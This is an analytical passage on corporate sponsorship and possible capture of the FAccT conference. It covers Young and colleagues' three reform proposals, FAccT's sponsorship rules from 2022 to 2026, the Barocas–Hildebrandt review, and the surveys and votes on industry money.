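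Aitken and colleagues argue that capture is "exceedingly difficult to prove" without evidence of intent, which often emerges only through litigation, or some way to know what would have happened without the companies. They nevertheless cite Young and colleagues for an example of how capture of FAccT led to conflicts of interest in peer review, but one conflicted paper does not show that capture caused the conflict.

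Changes in FAccT's sponsorship provide possible counterfactuals. Google lost its place as a sponsor in 2021. The Steering Committee turned Meta down in 2022, but Meta was back by 2025. A researcher could check whether papers critical of either company became more or less common around those dates, compared with papers about companies whose status did not change. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a similar test for individuals, comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. FAccT could also release anonymised data on the 660 submissions it did not accept in 2026, which would include any critical work that reviewers turned away.

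A count would still leave out work that nobody submitted. Young and colleagues note that companies often require outside researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements before studying how the companies' products are made, which limits what the researchers can report. Interviewing researchers about projects they dropped or never began would be a better way to find that kind of influence than counting published papers.

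## The three proposals and how the conference responded

Young and colleagues make three proposals: a shared register of research funding, a conference with far more activists and advocates, and a programme built around open disagreement. They do not propose banning corporate sponsors, which is surprising because they also write that FAccT is "not well-positioned to critically examine tech products" as long as technology companies fund and lead it.

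### A register of research funding

Young and colleagues' first proposal draws on medical guidelines by a committee of the US National Academies, which warned that people can disclose a conflict of interest and still do nothing about it. Managing the conflict may also require independent review, selling shares in the company or shielding students. The committee also wanted a standard questionnaire that a researcher could fill in once, with software to reformat the answers for each institution that asked for them.

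Young and colleagues want FAccT to lead the ACM in building a similar register for computing. Their model is ORCID, which gives each researcher a permanent identifier for use across institutions. The register would follow the funding of whole labs, departments and universities over many years. Data stewards at the ACM would manage confidentiality, and charts on its website would show who funds what. Universities often pool their money, so individual researchers may not know who funds them. In the paper, for example, Krafft discloses a salary that came mostly from a general university fund, made up mainly of student fees, into which Krafft had "limited visibility".

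A register like this would have added little to the Pymetrics audit, because the published paper already disclosed the company's payment to Northeastern. It also would not have settled whether reviewers should accept the paper. It would be more useful for studying the field as a whole, such as testing whether labs that receive Google money publish less criticism of Google.

FAccT introduced more detailed funding disclosures for authors at the 2022 conference, with an optional longer form about the role of employers and funders at each stage of the research. Young and colleagues acknowledge this and completed the longer form themselves. In April 2022, two months before they presented the paper, the Executive Committee made disclosure compulsory for its own members, who must also attest that no employer or funder has instructed them on committee decisions. The complaint in the December 2021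 letter about the lack of mandatory disclosure by authors may have contributed to these changes, but the paper came too late to have caused them.

The register does not appear to exist. FAccT's 2023 review did not cover it, because the Executive Committee had limited the review to sponsorship of the conference and excluded sponsored research.

### Activists and advocates in the majority

Young and colleagues would like activists and advocates to make up a much larger share of participants, "even a majority". They suggest that the organisers first pay activists to join focus groups and say what they would want from a conference. An academic gains a publication by attending FAccT, but that may be of little use to someone running a campaign. They also warn that inviting people is not enough if other participants hold all the power.

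Their main model is an April 2022 conference at the University of Michigan on social media influencers in South Asia and Africa, whose guests included comedians, politicians, dissidents and journalists. One guest was Gulalai Ismail, a Pashtun human rights activist whom the Pakistani government had seized at a protest in 2019. She credited her release to a social media campaign that algorithms had pushed into "Trending" lists. She also described how similar amplification had spread a video of girls dancing and made them targets for murder.

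Testimony like Ismail's can reveal harm that researchers would not think to look for, but it cannot replace statistical work, because people can be harmed without knowing it. A job applicant rejected by Pymetrics' software, for example, could not know how it treated other applicants for the same position.

FAccT has since given outsiders more opportunities to take part, though nothing suggests that they are close to a majority or that the organisers held the paid focus groups. It introduced a "Community Keynote" in 2022, and the 2025 attendee survey included a question about one. Most of the other activity is in CRAFT, the track for critique and for contributions from outside academia. At the 2025 conference in Athens, Charis Papaevangelou and colleagues held a CRAFT session on digital infrastructure in Greece, including Microsoft's data centres, at a local institute so that people could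 attend for free. The 2026 programme included a game about the working day of an Indian community health worker and a workshop on resistance to welfare algorithms in four countries.

### An agonistic programme

The third proposal rests on the work of the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe. She holds that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that an apparent consensus usually means some people had the power to shut others out. Her alternative, agonism, is to bring the conflict into the open. For FAccT, Young and colleagues suggest:

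- formal debates about how to advance fairness, accountability and transparency;
- CRAFT workshops in the main programme instead of alongside it;
- keynote speakers who treat the audience as people to be organised;
- a longer town hall, the meeting at which attendees question the organisers, with time for funding disclosure and conflicts of interest.

Agonism may help explain why Young and colleagues do not call for a ban on sponsors, since a debate needs opponents. But companies could send people to argue without paying for the event. They also want FAccT to follow the lead of the most marginalised people, which is hard to combine with a programme in which every side competes on equal terms.

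A respondent to the survey by Laufer and colleagues similarly suggested that FAccT invite people to challenge the assumptions, values and agenda of papers it has accepted. This might answer the complaint about manufactured consensus more directly than a debate would, especially if FAccT published each challenge next to the paper. Readers of the Pymetrics audit, for example, would then have seen the objections to its scope.

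CRAFT has not moved into the main programme. In 2026, FAccT still described it as "a dedicated track" for building relationships with people outside the conference.

### Sponsorship rules from 2022 to 2026

FAccT has changed its sponsorship rules more than its programme. For the 2022 conference it adopted a temporary approval process, set out in its *Sponsorship Benefits*. The Steering Committee voted on every new sponsor, and on a returning sponsor if at least two members objected. The organisers promised that a working group would review the policy for later years.

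The committee rejected Google and Meta under this process. The vote almost certainly took place before Young and colleagues presented their paper, because it decided who would sponsor the meeting where they presented it. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that the committee might reject only companies caught in a recent public controversy, while accepting similar companies.

Barocas and Hildebrandt then wrote the promised review, dated July 2023. They list Young and colleagues' paper among the works they read, but cite it in only one of their 22 numbered recommendations, which is to invite papers, tutorials and CRAFT sessions about sponsorship. They organised the recommendations around Klaudia Jaźwińska's blog posts instead. The December 2021 letter is more likely than the paper to have shaped the review, because the reviewers' mandate quotes the Executive Committee's reply to it.

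The recommendations were still awaiting the Steering Committee's approval in August 2023. The table compares the main ones with the sponsorship policy on FAccT's website three years later.

| Recommendation, July 2023 | Policy page, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| State that taking a sponsor's money does not imply endorsement | The statement is there |
| Publish the budget online, with the amount from each sponsor | Projected budget at the town hall; final budget on the conference's Slack |
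| Accept no more than 20% of sponsorship from any one sponsor | No cap; the top tier is still $75,000 |
| Set quotas for money from industry and other sectors | No quotas |
| Hold a vote on a sponsor only after two objections | Same rule |
| Exclude members from votes on their employers, their funders or direct competitors | No such rule in the voting procedure |

Despite the matches, the review may not have caused the changes. The no-endorsement statement, the two-objection rule and the budget report at the town hall were already in FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, which the organisers used to seek sponsors for the 2023 conference. Barocas and Hildebrandt had shown the Steering Committee their early findings, so they may have influenced that page before they finished the review.

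People in the conference's Slack messaging workspace can now see the final budget. The workspace's general channel had about 2,000 members when researchers counted them for a 2026 paper. This is less than Barocas and Hildebrandt wanted, because outsiders still cannot look up how much each company gave.

The missing 20% cap would have had little effect in 2022, when the four largest sponsors each gave 20.5% of the sponsorship money. For a $75,000 gift to stay within the cap, sponsors would have to give at least $375,000 in total, slightly more than they gave that year. The cap would matter more if the total fell, because each top-tier sponsor would then supply a larger share.

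Some rules have become looser. New sponsors no longer face an automatic vote, although the committee now hears about a proposed sponsor before the organisers first contact it, not only before they finalise the payment. For 2023, FAccT told sponsors not to organise parties or events connected with the conference. By August 2026 it was reviewing that policy and said only that it did not support events "focused on recruitment, brand promotion, or similar aims". Facebook's reception in Barcelona would have broken the 2023 rule, but a company might argue that the newer wording allows a similar party.

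Barocas and Hildebrandt also proposed that no organisation should have more than two members on the Steering Committee, where Microsoft had seven, and that no more than one member of the Executive Committee should come from industry. In 2023 only the Executive Committee had to disclose its funding and attest to its independence. The reviewers wanted the Steering Committee to do both, and its members have since begun to declare that they act as individuals.

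### The dispute over company money

Barocas works for Microsoft Research, and the review states that "Solon is himself conflicted." Some of its recommendations run against his employer's interests. The limit on seats would have taken away five of Microsoft's seven, and the voting rule would have stopped Barocas from voting on Microsoft's sponsorship. However, the Executive Committee had asked the reviewers to work through the implications of taking money only from foundations. The reviewers give several arguments against relying on foundations but no budget for a conference funded that way.

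Their most practical argument for sponsorship is that it keeps registration fees down and pays for travel, which makes it easier for students, members of civil society and researchers from poorer countries to attend. Charging companies' employees more to register would replace only part of the money, and companies cutting costs might send fewer people. The argument is strong, but it shows only that FAccT needs the money, not that it must come from sponsors.

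Barocas and Hildebrandt also describe sponsorship as a tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems FAccT studies. They would prefer governments to collect a real tax and distribute it through independent research funders, but they point out that many governments do not. The comparison is weak because a company, unlike a taxpayer, can stop paying whenever it likes. A top-tier sponsor also gets something in return, including its logo in the venue, thanks from the stage, up to eight free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them.

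Third, the reviewers argue that foundation money is scarce and that FAccT should leave it to civil society groups, which cannot easily turn to industry. This would matter if FAccT and those groups were applying for the same grants, but the reviewers do not show that they are. They are more convincing on independence, noting that many foundations are funded by fortunes made in industry and invest in the companies whose sponsorship FAccT might want to avoid.

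One argument against sponsorship is that a company that sponsors a conference on AI ethics looks more ethical, whether or not it influences the papers. Barocas and Hildebrandt acknowledge this risk, and their main answer to it is the no-endorsement statement. They oppose detailed criteria for choosing sponsors because a company that met the criteria could claim that FAccT had approved its conduct. But the no-endorsement statement is in the small print of a policy page, while the organisers thank sponsors aloud at the opening and closing sessions.

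Critics also object that sponsorship creates dependence. An organiser who needs a company's money next year may find it hard to refuse a request this year, even if the rules give sponsors no say. The reviewers propose paying for the essential parts of the conference out of registration fees and spending sponsors' money only on extras. The conference could then still take place if it lost a sponsor. But the extras include travel grants, so the people with the least money would be the first to lose out.

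### Surveys, a town hall and an online vote

There are three sources on what people at FAccT think about industry money, and none of them is a representative poll.

Only 42 of the 60 participants in the 2022 survey by Laufer and colleagues answered its open questions about FAccT's faults and how to fix them. Industry's influence was the second major theme in their comments on how the conference is run, after the quality of peer review. One respondent wanted stricter funding disclosure, fewer corporate researchers among the organisers and more support for CRAFT. Others hoped that FAccT would find a way for industry to "meaningfully contribute". Some members therefore shared Young and colleagues' concerns before the paper appeared, but the survey doesn't show how many.

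The second source is the town hall at the 2025 conference in Athens. David Gray Widder, a researcher who studies military funding of AI, argued there that Microsoft and Amazon were military contractors and should not sponsor an AI ethics conference. He objected in particular to their cloud contracts with the US and Israeli governments during the war in Gaza. He then invited people who agreed with him to stand. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, describe applause and a standing ovation.

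According to a presenter of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Widder had gone round the conference in the preceding days asking people whether they would stand. The presenter thought about 90% of the room stood, while a friend of Widder's thought about half did. It is also unclear what they were supporting. Widder called for an end to sponsorship by military contractors, but in the podcast he also described the question as whether FAccT should think more about the contractors' role. Some people who stood may have agreed only with the second, milder position, and others may have felt awkward about staying seated.

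Dudy and colleagues ran the third exercise, an online vote in June and July 2025 using Polis, a tool that lets people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Six people at a CRAFT session wrote the first 33 statements, and the final list had 59. The organisers advertised the vote on FAccT's Slack and mailing list, and 128 people chose to take part. Voting was anonymous, so nobody can check how well the voters represented FAccT's members, and a person with several devices could have voted more than once.

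More than 80 people voted on the statement that big corporations should not sponsor FAccT. Of these, 34% agreed and 43% disagreed, a difference of between 7 and 12 people. Opinion was also split on whether FAccT should take only as much industry money as it needs to operate, with 38% in favour and 28% against.

Voters agreed much more on whether to keep the financial help for attendees that sponsorship pays for. Only 3% supported ending it to cut sponsorship to a minimum, and 72% opposed this. The voters clearly valued the grants but had not settled who should fund them. This supports the defenders' argument about access, though it does not show that the voters preferred companies to other funders.

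Another statement combined two claims, so the vote on it doesn't clearly show how much support Young and colleagues had. It said that FAccT should include more people and topics from outside the US and Europe, and that it should scrutinise the prominence of corporate papers and narratives. No more than 50 people voted, and 72% of them agreed, but they could not answer the two parts separately. Dudy and colleagues count the same result as support for geographical diversity in one place and for scrutiny of companies in another.

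Young, Katell and Krafft conclude that opinion on corporate funding is more complex than the ovation suggested. But the ovation and the vote do not necessarily conflict. If about half the room stood, that share is not very far from the 34% who voted to refuse big corporate sponsors, especially since the town hall was public and Widder had asked only about military contractors.

### How other researchers have used the paper

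Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald also criticised FAccT at the 2022 conference. In *CounterFAccTual*, they argued that its research concentrates on the design of algorithmic systems, although what happens when institutions use the systems matters more for justice. Their criticism does not depend on corporate capture, since a conference with no company money could make the same mistake if most of its members were trained to design systems.

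Later authors have tended to cite Young and colleagues for their account of corporate influence, not for their proposals. Aitken and colleagues cite the paper when discussing the capture of FAccT, but they also borrow its phrase about the "enmeshment" of industry and academic research to describe what might be harmless collaboration. Dudy and colleagues, who studied how members want FAccT to change, cite a later paper by Meg Young on participation in AI but not the 2022 critique.

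According to Barocas and Hildebrandt, the language-processing conference ACL adapted its policy on sponsors and conflicts of interest directly from FAccT's. FAccT has thus set an example for at least one other conference, though not through the funding register that Young and colleagues had in mind.
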